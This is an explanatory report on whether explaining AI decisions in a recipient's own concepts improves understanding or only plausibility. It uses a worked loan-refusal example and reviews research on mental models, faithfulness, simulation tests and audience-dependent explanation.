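# Explaining AI decisions in the recipient's own concepts: effects on understanding and the risk of misleading

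## What it means to explain a decision in someone's own concepts

An AI system that makes or recommends a decision can also explain why it produced that output. Most methods in explainable AI, the field that develops such explanations, produce the same kind of explanation for everyone, while a personalised explanation varies with the recipient. One long-standing proposal is to state the system's reasons in concepts the recipient already holds, on the theory that people take in something new more easily when it comes in terms they know. This may help people understand the system, or it may only make them feel that they understand it.

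A small loan model illustrates the difference. Every applicant starts at +1.0, the model subtracts points, and the bank approves the loan if the total is 0 or above. One applicant loses 1.2 for debt relative to income, 0.9 for recently opened accounts and 0.6 for the district's default rate (the share of borrowers there who fail to repay). The total is −1.7, so the bank refuses the loan.

A bank can explain why it refused an applicant credit by listing the weights of the features, which are the items of information its model scores: debt −1.2, recent accounts −0.9, district default rate −0.6. Or it can tell the applicant, "you owe too much for what you earn". This is an own-concept explanation, a personalised explanation in concepts the recipient already holds, but it leaves out the recent accounts and the district default rate.

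Lenders in the United States, who must by law give reasons for a refusal, can also use sample forms from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The first form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons for a lender to tick, plus "Other". One of them, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", is the applicant's sentence in a bank's vocabulary. None of the listed reasons covers a district's default rate, and the CFPB does not let a lender tick the closest one, such as "Length of residence", in place of the factor it used. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, a lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The American rule therefore puts accuracy before familiarity when the two conflict. The rule still stands.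 Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 but kept the duty to notify.

### Concepts, user models and mental models

A concept is a category that a person or a system uses to sort cases, such as "owes too much" or "striped". People and machines don't necessarily share concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and they expect that even the concepts that seem shared would differ on closer inspection. For example, a language model's concept of positive sentiment is not quite the same as a person's. The loan model has a small version of this problem. The applicant may use "too much" to mean "more than I can pay back each month", whereas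 the model has only a ratio and a number of points to subtract.

The terms "user model" and "mental model" are also easy to confuse. A user model is the system's record or estimate of what the recipient knows, believes and can recognise. A mental model is the recipient's picture of how the system works, used to predict what it will do. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use "mental model" for both, because they want the person and the machine each to build a model of the other. They take their definition from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who describes a mental model as an internal representation of external reality that people construct to understand and reason about the world.

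It is useful to keep separate names for the user model and the mental model because either can be right while the other is wrong. The bank's user model may correctly record that the applicant understands debt and income but has never met the term "default rate", while the applicant may mistakenly believe that the bank looks only at debts. A good explainer uses the user model to correct the applicant's mental model.

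Standard explanations also rest on a user model. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, point out that any system that deals with people has at least an implicit user model, because its designers made assumptions about who would use it. The designers of a form with a box for "excessive obligations", for example, assume that readers know what obligations are. Anyone designing an explanation is therefore choosing between a generic guess about the recipient and a specific one.

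The idea of fitting an explanation to a particular person comes from the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that reasoned from handwritten rules. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a medical prototype that adjusted its explanation to an expertise level from 1 to 10, which the recipient entered. Kass and Finin then argued for recording individual beliefs, including which terms a person understands, and proposed that a program could learn these by "eavesdropping" on its own conversation with the person. Building such records was laborious, and the programs could vary their wording only within narrow limits. Language models have removed much of the limit on wording. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent built on a language model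 that turns technical output into different accounts for data scientists, analysts and experts in the field of application. Kim and colleagues go further and want a conversation over many turns, in which the model infers what the person knows and where the person is confused.

### Four things an explainer can personalise

An explainer can adapt four things to the recipient: which facts it selects, which concepts it uses to state them, how much detail it includes, and the tone or format. This report is mainly about the choice of concepts. Many studies of personalised explanation vary something else, so their results are only indirect evidence about that choice.

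*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) addresses which facts an explanation should include. It gives the example of a household robot that has put a birthday cake out on the patio. If the owner asks why, "the cake needs to be kept cool" is true but doesn't help, because the owner already knows that and expected to find the cake in the fridge. The useful fact is that the cake does not fit in the fridge. The paper therefore proposes that the robot use its memory of earlier dealings with the same person to estimate which part of its reasoning is probably new to them. By that standard, "you owe too much for what you earn" could be a poor explanation for the loan applicant, who very likely knows about the debt but not that the district counts.

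The choice of what to include in an explanation can also depend on the recipient's expertise. Paris (1988), in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, compared descriptions of the same devices in adult and junior encyclopedias. The adult entries described an object's parts and their properties, while the junior entries explained how it works, such as how sound waves move a telephone's diaphragm and how the current varies. A program that only shortened the expert text would have missed this different kind of information.

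Wallis and Shortliffe varied the amount of detail in an explanation. Their program stored a chain of causes and rated each step for complexity. By default, it mentioned the steps rated between the recipient's expertise level and two points above it, along with any it treated as especially important. For a recipient at level 3, it gave only one step between overactive parathyroid glands and kidney stones, which was too much calcium in the blood. If the recipient asked for more detail, it added bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The program left out the harder steps but did not put the remaining ones into easier words, so it called the calcium step "hypercalcemia" even for a novice.

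In *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, Conati, Verbert and colleagues report on a tutoring program that gave students hints about an algorithm and could explain why it gave each one. With the explanations, strong readers were less confused by the hints, but weaker readers were more confused, probably because of the amount of text. They suggest using fewer words and more pictures for weaker readers. This would personalise the format of an explanation to a student's reading skill, which doesn't require knowing any of the student's concepts.

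Recent systems tend to change several aspects of an explanation at once. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted explanations of task plans to profiles such as AI expert, domain expert and non-expert. The study reports that understanding tended to rise with the adapted versions, although independent evaluators could not always tell which profile an explanation was for. Because such a rewrite can change the facts, wording and length together, a rise in understanding does not show that the concepts caused it.

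The loan example has the same flaw. If applicants did better with the sentence than with the list, the cause might be the familiar words or having one reason to read instead of three. A fairer comparison would set the list against "you owe too much for what you earn, you have opened several accounts lately, and many borrowers in your district fail to repay". Both versions would then cover the same three factors, and they would differ only in their concepts and in whether they include the numbers.

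### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation states the factors that produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the recipient. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stress that an explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then explains another component's decisions. Its explanations will read well, but they are not guaranteed to match what the other component did. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. The concern has grown with language models, whose fluent explanations can hide spurious correlations and other faults, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A likely result is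 overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

Kass and Finin had made a similar distinction between explaining and justifying in expert systems. A speaker who explains gives what he believes is the correct answer and intends the hearer to know it, while a speaker who justifies intends only that the hearer accept something as support. They also advised that a convincing justification should argue from facts the hearer already believes. A user model supplies those facts, so it will help a system persuade as well as explain clearly.

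Whether "you owe too much for what you earn" is a faithful explanation of a loan decision depends on what the sentence claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, because an explanation must be accurate about the model but the requirement leaves open which claim the explanation makes. The loan sentence can be read in at least three ways.

| What the sentence might claim | Check on the model | Result |
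|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the debt | Remove the debt penalty: −1.7 becomes −0.5 | True |
| The debt is enough for a refusal | Keep only the debt penalty: 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | True |
| Without the debt the bank would approve | Remove the debt penalty: −0.5 is still below 0 | False |

An applicant who wants the loan will probably take the explanation to mean the last of these, which is the false one. No single change would get the loan approved, but removing the debt penalty together with either of the others would.

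### Tested and felt understanding

Felt understanding is the recipient's own rating of how well they understand, while tested understanding is measured by their performance, above all in predicting the system's output on new cases. Felt understanding also differs from plausibility, because an applicant may find the bank's reason entirely convincing and still admit they have no idea how the model works.

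Researchers mostly test understanding with two tasks, which Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took from earlier work and refined. In one, forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a given input. The applicant might see the file of a stranger with the same debt burden, no new accounts, and a home in a district where nobody defaults. The score is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, a refusal. Someone who has read only "you owe too much for what you earn" will predict this correctly.

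In counterfactual simulation, the person starts from a case whose output they know and predicts how that output would change if the input changed. Suppose the applicant pays off the whole debt and changes nothing else. An applicant who read the sentence will most likely predict approval, but the model gives 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.5, and the bank refuses again. Someone with the weight list can get the right answer by doing the sum, provided they also know the starting score of +1.0 and the pass mark of 0. The same explanation can therefore let a person pass the other test but fail this one, which covers what they most want to know.

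If people are asked to predict the same case that the explanation covers, the explanation can reveal the answer. For example, anyone who knows the starting score and the pass mark can work out the refusal from the list of weights. In their forward task, Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases that had not been explained. They also used equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that nobody could score well by guessing the true answer, and measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison for language models. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain in accuracy is the explanation's effect.

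Feeling that one understands is a poor substitute for this work. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, none of them personalised, on 32 undergraduates and found clear gains in very few conditions. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not appear to predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation. A composite of several methods was among the best rated but brought no clear improvement.

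### The argument in four premises

The case for own-concept explanations runs as follows.

1. People grasp a system by fitting it to concepts they hold.
2. An explainer can learn which concepts those are.
3. The model's real reasons can be stated in those concepts.
4. People who receive such a statement understand the model better than people who receive a standard explanation.

If all four premises hold, an explanation meant to be understood should use the recipient's concepts. But the premises are about different things, so evidence for one gives little support to the others.

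The first is a claim about human psychology, and research on mental models is directly relevant to it. Kass and Finin argued for a version of it, saying that familiar terms make an explanation easier to understand because unfamiliar ones need explanations of their own, but they did not test this.

The second premise concerns the user model. Kass and Finin noted that asking people what they know takes time and that people are often mistaken about it. Systems can now infer some things from behaviour. In preliminary work, Conati and colleagues predicted students' reading proficiency from eye movements with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds. This is still far from knowing whether a student has the concept of a default rate, let alone what the student takes it to mean.

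The third premise concerns the model rather than the recipient. The loan model poses little difficulty because people chose and named its three features. Larger credit models can have many more features. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that groups related features into factors a lender can communicate, so that several measures of credit history become one reason. Such methods assume that a suitable human concept exists. When a system's internal features match no concept the recipient has, there is a vocabulary mismatch. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go-playing program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and nobody has yet understood whatever general pattern lay behind it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any machine concept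 in ordinary words, but the description could be long and cumbersome, which would defeat much of its purpose.

This premise also carries most of the risk. If it fails while the first two hold, the explainer knows which words the recipient will find natural but has no true reason to express in those words. It could still produce "you owe too much for what you earn", and the applicant could not tell that the model had based its score on something else.

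The fourth premise is a comparison, so testing it requires a measure of understanding and a rival explanation that covers the same facts. Doing better than no explanation would not be enough. The standard explanation is also a fairly strong baseline. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, one of the few clear successes was LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around a single case by a weighted sum of features. LIME raised people's accuracy on tabular data, the kind of data a loan file contains, by about 11 percentage points, and its explanations were very close to the bank's list of weights.

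## How people understand a system through a mental model

The first premise is that people understand a system by building a mental model of it from concepts they already have. Psychologists have good evidence that mental models help people. The evidence that this benefit depends on familiar concepts is newer and more limited.

### Four accounts of a mental model

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and uses it to anticipate events. On this account, an applicant refused a loan uses a mental model of the bank to predict what it would decide if their debt were lower. Craik did not think all reasoning works this way. According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, he believed that people reason with verbal rules.

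In his 1983 book *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason with models rather than rules. These models have the same structure as the things they represent, much as an architect's model has a wall wherever the building will have one. In an example from a University at Buffalo reading list, some of the parents are drivers and all of the drivers are scientists, so some of the parents are scientists. A logician can derive this from the form of the sentences. On Johnson-Laird's account, a person imagines a few parents, makes some of them drivers, makes every driver a scientist, and sees that some of the parents are scientists. A mental model in this sense is a general tool for inference, and people can build one from a sentence they have just heard.

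Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited another book called *Mental Models* in the same year. Its contributors were more interested in what people believe about particular subjects, such as electrical circuits or moving objects. The models they describe consist of knowledge that people bring to a problem, and this knowledge can be wrong in ways specific to its subject.

In a chapter for that collection, Donald Norman concluded from watching many people at many tasks that their mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget the details of systems they haven't used for a while, confuse similar devices, and have very little ability to "run" a model in their heads. They also keep habits they know are superstitious because these take little effort and save thinking.

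These accounts lead to different expectations of an explanation. If Craik is right, the applicant needs to know the parts of the loan model and how they connect in order to simulate it. If Norman is right, the applicant may forget half of those parts within a month and confuse the rest with another bank's rules. In *Mental Models Concepts* (1997), Doyle and Ford complain that researchers use the same term despite marked differences of opinion about what it means, which makes their results hard to combine. The experiments below mostly avoid this problem by measuring what people can do with a mental model, however it is defined.

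### Learning a device with and without a model

People may not need to know how a system works to use it. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) gives the example of the telephone, which almost everyone can use, though very few people know what happens inside the network. To find out when such knowledge helps, Kieras and Bovair built a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. They asked 40 people to learn ten procedures for it, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The aim of a procedure was usually to make one of the lights flash.

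Half of the people learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned that the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The knob selected an accumulator, and a button released its energy to the phasers. This group had a diagram of the system on the wall and had to answer every question in a quiz about the system before going on. Both groups then had the same training in the procedures.

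The model group took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, 28% less than the rote group's 270 seconds. Over three later tests, the model group carried out 80% of the procedures correctly, compared with 67% for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair had also put unnecessary steps into some procedures. A week later, the model group skipped those steps in 48% of the cases where they could, compared with 16% for the rote group. However, people spent 19 minutes learning the model and then saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures.

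In a second experiment, ten people worked out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had learned the model found their first procedure in an average of 7.4 actions; the minimum was 7. Four of the other five started with a procedure that takes only 5 actions, but they tried an average of 26 before finding it. People without the model worked from left to right or went through the combinations, and some suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. By their third round of malfunctions, they needed no more actions than the model group had needed in its second.

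Kieras and Bovair conclude that a model helps when it lets people infer what to do, even if it is shallow or fictional. By this standard, the bank's full scoring rule would be a useful model for the loan applicant, but "you owe too much for what you earn" would not.

The experiment is weaker evidence about familiar concepts. Most of the participants knew *Star Trek*, but Kieras and Bovair compared the *Star Trek* model with no model at all, not with the same diagram and an unfamiliar story. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras reports that information about a system's overall function and principles is not important for learning to operate it. This suggests that participants benefited from knowing how the components were connected and that the starship story added little.

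In one malfunction, the phasers themselves were dead. A light showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the secondary one, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week after training, only 11% of the model group handled this fault correctly, compared with 21% of the rote group. Apparently people had reduced several procedures to a single rule, "try the other one", and followed it even if they had passed a quiz on the diagram.

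### How sound and how complete an explanation is

Unlike a control panel, many AI systems change with the person who uses them. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio service that adapted to their taste, and let them use it as they liked for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the program chose songs. This second group learned, for instance, that the program measured how similar two artists were by comparing the words people use to describe them, and that it gave some words more weight than others. A listener who knows this can see why asking for "Merseybeat" steers the station better than asking for "oldies".

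The researchers tested people's mental models with six questions about how to get a certain result from the station. They scored each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, then multiplied it by the person's confidence, from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to +24. The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on both the first and fifth days. Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, so five days of use had taught people little about how the service worked.

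On the first day, people who had only the short tutorial rated their confidence in their account of the system at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the others. By the fifth day, their confidence had risen to 5.25, close to the others' 5.3, but a clear gap in tested understanding remained between the two groups.

The result supports mental models, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for explaining systems in people's own concepts. Only one of the 62 people had any background in computer science, and the longer tutorial included a standard information-retrieval technique for weighting words. People did better because a researcher had taught them something new, with slides and demonstrations.

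A year later, the team varied the explanations themselves in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which separates two qualities that are often both called "faithful". An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. On its narrowest reading, the explanation "you owe too much for what you earn" is sound but far from complete.

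In the study, 17 people each received up to eight song recommendations, with the reasons on paper. The program chose songs with 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed a sample of those trees, less sound ones showed a single tree that roughly imitated them, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. The explanations also varied in completeness, or how many kinds of information they included. The most complete version included a flow chart of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners whose habits the program had used, while the least complete left out the chart and showed five listeners.

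People given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for their mental models, although the researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm people and a middling version to work best. Most of the people given the middling version scored near the bottom. Sound but incomplete explanations also produced some of the worst mental models. Complete but unsound explanations did better on understanding but worse on trust. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in this group, and one of them couldn't see why the program kept going back to loudness.

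Each group had only four or five people, so these results need follow-up and can't be treated as reliable measurements. They still give a reason to worry about a bank that tells an applicant only one true thing. But the comparison is loose, because the study's sound but incomplete explanations were complicated to read, while the bank's sentence is simple.

More recent work suggests that how detail is presented also matters. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports that detailed explanations did not consistently work better than summaries when people received everything at once. People who could open the detail step by step took in significantly more, and reported about as much mental effort as those who read a summary. People still preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable.

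No amount of detail in an explanation fully prevents people from misunderstanding a system. All 17 people in the song study had a sheet that listed every input to the program, yet each of them assumed at some point that it used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the sheet several times and then asked whether the program took account of the lyrics. People seem to have assumed that the program worked from their own idea of what makes a song appealing.

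### When people can predict an algorithm

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tests the premise most directly. It starts from the observation that people can predict some systems that are too complex for anyone to follow. If a large language model sorts posts into political and non-political ones, most people can guess its answers without knowing anything about its billions of parameters, because they know what politics is. A program that ranks posts by their share of commas is far simpler, but hardly anyone would work out what it was doing from its output.

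Popowski and colleagues propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | An algorithm that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes readily to mind in that setting | Ranks posts by commas as a share of punctuation |
| Compact | The concept forms a single unit for the person | Ranks posts by likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views |
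| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the concept alike | Ranks posts by how caring they are, using a classifier of middling accuracy |

The criteria that a concept be available, compact and aligned are derived from the work of Johnson-Laird and Norman. In this work, people form a mental model by noticing what a system responds to, combining this into one representation, and running the representation to get a prediction. An unavailable concept stops people from noticing what the system responds to, one that isn't compact stops them from combining what they notice, and a misaligned one gives them the wrong prediction.

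Whether an algorithm is aligned for a person depends on what that person knows, not on how complex the algorithm is. Expert chess players see a position as a few familiar patterns, while novices see separate pieces. Similarly, a doctor may see one disorder in a cluster of symptoms that a layperson would have to remember one by one. People also disagree about what is toxic or funny, so the same algorithm can be aligned for one person and misaligned for another. This part of the theory comes closest to supporting personalised explanation.

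To test it, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each of them to one of 25 algorithms for ranking a social media feed, about 50 people per algorithm. Together, the algorithms covered every combination of meeting and failing the three criteria. Five met all three. One of these ranked posts by likes, and the others ranked them by date, severe toxicity, how factual the post sounded, and writing quality. Three of the five used large neural networks.

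Each person first studied a feed of political posts ranked by their algorithm. It showed six posts from the top of the ranking and six from the bottom, with more on request. Nobody told the participants what the algorithm was. They then saw pairs of new posts and chose the one that the algorithm would rank higher, which is a form of forward simulation. They got feedback on ten practice pairs and none on the 30 test pairs. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so no pair required a fine distinction. Guessing would score 50%.

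People were right 85% of the time on the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time on the other twenty. On average, they did better on each of the five than on any of the twenty, scoring 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each criterion changes the odds of a correct answer, alone and in combination. No single criterion or pair had a statistically significant effect, but the term for all three together did. Its coefficient of 1.826 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*^1.826, or about 6.2. For an algorithm that meets every criterion, the published coefficients for the single and pairwise effects alone would give a typical person about a 57% chance of being right, and adding the three-way term raises it to about 89%. A familiar concept therefore hardly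 made an algorithm easier to predict if the algorithm mixed that concept with others or applied it erratically.

After the test, people described in their own words what they thought their algorithm did, and two of the researchers rated how well each description matched what it actually did. People whose mental model matched completely had predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 90% for those with a strong but imperfect match and 55% for those whose model was entirely wrong. Only 133 of the 1,250 people had a strong or complete match, and 125 of those 133 had worked with one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. People had trouble finding the right concept, but those who found it rarely made mistakes in applying it.

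The participants who worked out the concept for themselves may have been more attentive or better at such puzzles, so an explanation that gives people the right concept might not produce the same 97.5% accuracy.

Some participants predicted accurately without understanding the algorithm. One chose whichever post had fewer words and got 87% right, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. About 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. They had relied on something that happened to correlate with the real factor in this collection of posts. This is a weakness of forward simulation as a test of understanding, and counterfactual simulation could expose such mistaken models. If someone adds words to a post and leaves its likes, retweets and views alone, a participant who believes the algorithm favors short posts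 will wrongly expect the post to drop.

There are also reasons for caution about the finding that only all three criteria together made a difference. The researchers classified the algorithms themselves and did not measure what came to participants' minds. In an earlier version of the study, algorithms that were available and aligned had a significant advantage even without being compact. The researchers traced this largely to an algorithm that divided likes by views, which people predicted well by using other cues that happened to agree with it. When the researchers chose posts where those cues did not agree with the algorithm, accuracy fell. They then dropped that algorithm and two others and ran the larger study. This was reasonable, but it means they chose the final set of algorithms knowing which one had caused trouble.

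The study's most important limit for this argument is that participants saw rankings and feedback but never an explanation. The study supports the premise that people understand a system by finding a concept they hold that fits it, but not the conclusion that an explanation in the recipient's own concepts works better than a standard one. The results are also compatible with standard explanations working well. Everyone could be told "This feed puts the posts with the most commas first", and that would probably solve the problem of availability, since people know what a comma is but don't think of it.

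The theory also shows that rewording could only partly help the loan applicant. "Many borrowers in your district fail to repay" turns the default rate into something the applicant can think about, but debt, new accounts and the district remain three separate ideas. A bank could make the explanation compact by mentioning only the debt, though the explanation would then no longer be aligned with the model.

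### Folk theories

People who have no concept that fits a system rely on one that fits poorly. Researchers call the resulting beliefs folk theories, which are informal and usually incomplete ideas about how a system works. In one study, 44% of participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, such as likes, replies and views, believed that it played a part. Another common guess was the date of the post, which 19% named when it was irrelevant. Social media users expect both to matter, and the engagement numbers were visible on every post.

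Feedback did not reliably correct people's theories. More than 50 participants described adding factors to their theory when a practice question contradicted it. One began with the date, added engagement after some wrong answers, and then wondered whether political text mattered too. People who did this seldom said how the factors combined, which made their theories hard to use and hard to refute. Popowski and colleagues think that such loose collections of factors can lead to overconfidence, similar to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their understanding of how things work.

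Folk theories outside the laboratory are similar. Users learn them from one another and often hold several at once. A typical theory is that the algorithm shows people whatever the platform wants them to see. This can explain any post after the fact, so it satisfies users who want an explanation, but it doesn't help them predict the next post.

### When the familiar concept is wrong

The main objection to explaining AI decisions in the recipient's own concepts is that doing so may strengthen a misconception. If people understand a system through the concepts they hold, their misunderstandings of it will come from those concepts too.

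Psychologists who study conceptual change look at how people replace one concept with another. In a well-known example from the early 1990s, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer asked children about the shape of the Earth. Some children had heard that it is round but still thought of the ground as flat, so they imagined a disc, or a hollow ball with people living on a flat surface inside. They had accepted what adults told them but changed its meaning to fit what they already believed.

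Adults do something similar with software. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and others of a system that predicted whether office workers were free to be interrupted. When users saw evidence that contradicted their idea of how the system worked, they often tried to make the evidence fit. The radio listeners who had only the short tutorial are a milder case, since they grew more confident over five days without learning much.

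Suppose the loan applicant believes that banks look only at debts. "You owe too much for what you earn" fits this belief, so the applicant will accept it without question. If the applicant pays off the debt and the bank refuses again, the applicant can keep the belief by assuming that the bank's records are out of date. A standard explanation that mentions a "district default rate" would be harder to understand, but it would at least show the applicant that the belief was incomplete. The objection therefore applies especially to explanations that people find familiar, because nothing in them prompts people to reconsider what they believe.

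Defenders of own-concept explanations can reply that an explanation can start from a person's concept and still change it. *Beware the Rationalization Trap*, a position paper on explaining language models, argues that truthful understanding depends on an explanation's quality and completeness as well as its fit with the recipient's mental model. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue for anticipating what people will wrongly infer from an explanation, including things it never stated, and suggest pairing it with another explanation to compensate.

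For the loan applicant, such a pair might read: "You owe too much for what you earn. Paying off the debt would not be enough by itself, because you have also opened several accounts lately and many borrowers in your district fail to repay." The first sentence states what the applicant already thinks, and the second corrects the part that is false. An applicant who understood both would pass the counterfactual test that the first sentence alone would lead them to fail.

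The reply is sensible, but none of these experiments tests it. A test would give people with a known misconception either an explanation that addresses it or an equally informative one that does not. The radio study does suggest that a correction should come early, since the differences the first tutorial produced were still there five days later. People can also mislearn a correct model. In Kieras and Bovair's study, a couple of participants studied the diagram, passed the quiz and still seemed to think that the selector knob controlled the flow of power into the accumulators, when it only chose which accumulator would supply the phasers. In other cases, the person will have no concept close enough to the right one to be corrected, and the explainer will have to teach a new one.

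The reply also requires more of the explainer than the original proposal did. The bank has to know which words the applicant understands, and it also has to foresee that the applicant will wrongly conclude from them that paying off the debt would be enough. Otherwise, it would not know to correct that conclusion.

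## How an explainer models a listener and chooses what to say

The second premise is that an explainer can learn which concepts a recipient holds. There is little point in learning this unless a good explanation varies with the person who asks for it, which is an older question in philosophy. There are good reasons to think that it does, and some evidence that a system can learn useful things about a person by testing them. But most of that evidence comes from small tasks in which researchers had listed in advance everything a person might believe.

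### Why a good explanation depends on who asks

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast class. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, illustrate this with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "Adam" wants to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, while someone who stresses "apple" wants to know why he chose that rather than another food. A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may likewise be thinking of a neighbour who got a loan. If the neighbour owes just as much relative to income, "you owe too much for what you earn" does not answer the question.

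The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explanations follow the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people try to say what is relevant and leave out what the other person already knows. Tim Miller brought this work to AI in a 2019 review of research on how people explain things. He complained that designers of AI explanations relied mostly on their own sense of what a good explanation is. Miller also observed that people who ask why something happened often don't state the alternative they are comparing it with. Spillner and colleagues point out that this alternative usually seems obvious to the person asking, but a machine has to prompt for it or guess.

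Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had set no limit on what could count as relevant, so with a suitable choice of relevance, anything could explain anything else. This is a serious problem for explanations in the recipient's own concepts. An applicant who believes in astrology might be satisfied with an explanation that Mercury was in retrograde. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks the way scientists communicate has little to do with what explanation is. He compares this communication to the atmospheric distortion that astronomers study only to see the stars more clearly.

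Harding and colleagues answer the objection by separating what is true from what is worth saying. A statement explains an event only if it names something that helped cause it. Salmon's example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knew very little biology might find the outcome less surprising after hearing about the pills, but the pills don't explain it because they had nothing to do with it. The Mercury explanation fails for the same reason.

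Many statements will pass the test, and the choice among them depends on the audience. After a fatal road accident, a doctor may blame the death on bleeding, a lawyer on the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder on the brakes, and a town planner on the tall shrubs at the corner. Van Fraassen used this example, which came from Norwood Russell Hanson, to argue that explanations have no single relation to what they explain. Harding and colleagues think all four are describing parts of the same network of causes to audiences with different needs. If the doctor had seen the crash and a court wanted to know whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help.

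### Choosing among true statements

Harding and colleagues turn this into a formal rule. They represent what a person knows as a set of possible situations, each with a probability. "Because of the debt" rules out every situation in which the debt was not a cause, and the remaining ones become proportionately more likely. The person then acts on these new beliefs, and the explanation is good to the extent that they do better as a result:

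*Goodness of a statement = expected reward after hearing it − expected reward before*

If the result is below zero, the explainer should have said nothing. When choosing what to say, the explainer also subtracts a penalty for statements that are long or hard to follow.

If the recipient only wants to predict what the system will do, the rule is to choose the true statement that most improves their expected predictions after they update their beliefs.

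In the loan example, suppose two applicants know that everyone starts at +1.0 and that the pass mark is 0. Each has heard of only one penalty, and the bank can mention one more and how many points it deducts.

| What the applicant knows | Estimate now | After hearing about debt | After hearing about recent accounts | After hearing about the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt only | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
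| Recent accounts only | +0.1 | −1.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The true total is −1.7, so the first applicant's estimate is 1.5 points too high. Hearing about the recent accounts cuts the error to 0.6, while hearing about the district cuts it only to 0.9. The second applicant expected to get the loan, and the best single reason to give them is "You owe too much for what you earn." The first applicant would learn nothing from that reason. The bank has to tell the two applicants different things to bring both their estimates to −1.1.

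The answer also depends on which predictions count. After hearing about the recent accounts, the first applicant will calculate that paying off the debt would bring the total to 1.0 − 0.9 = +0.1, enough for approval. The model would still refuse, so the reason that most improved the estimate doesn't correct this mistake. A better choice might be "paying off the debt would not be enough by itself", which also implies that the other penalties add up to more than 1.0, so the total is below −1.2. However, the applicant still wouldn't know what else to change.

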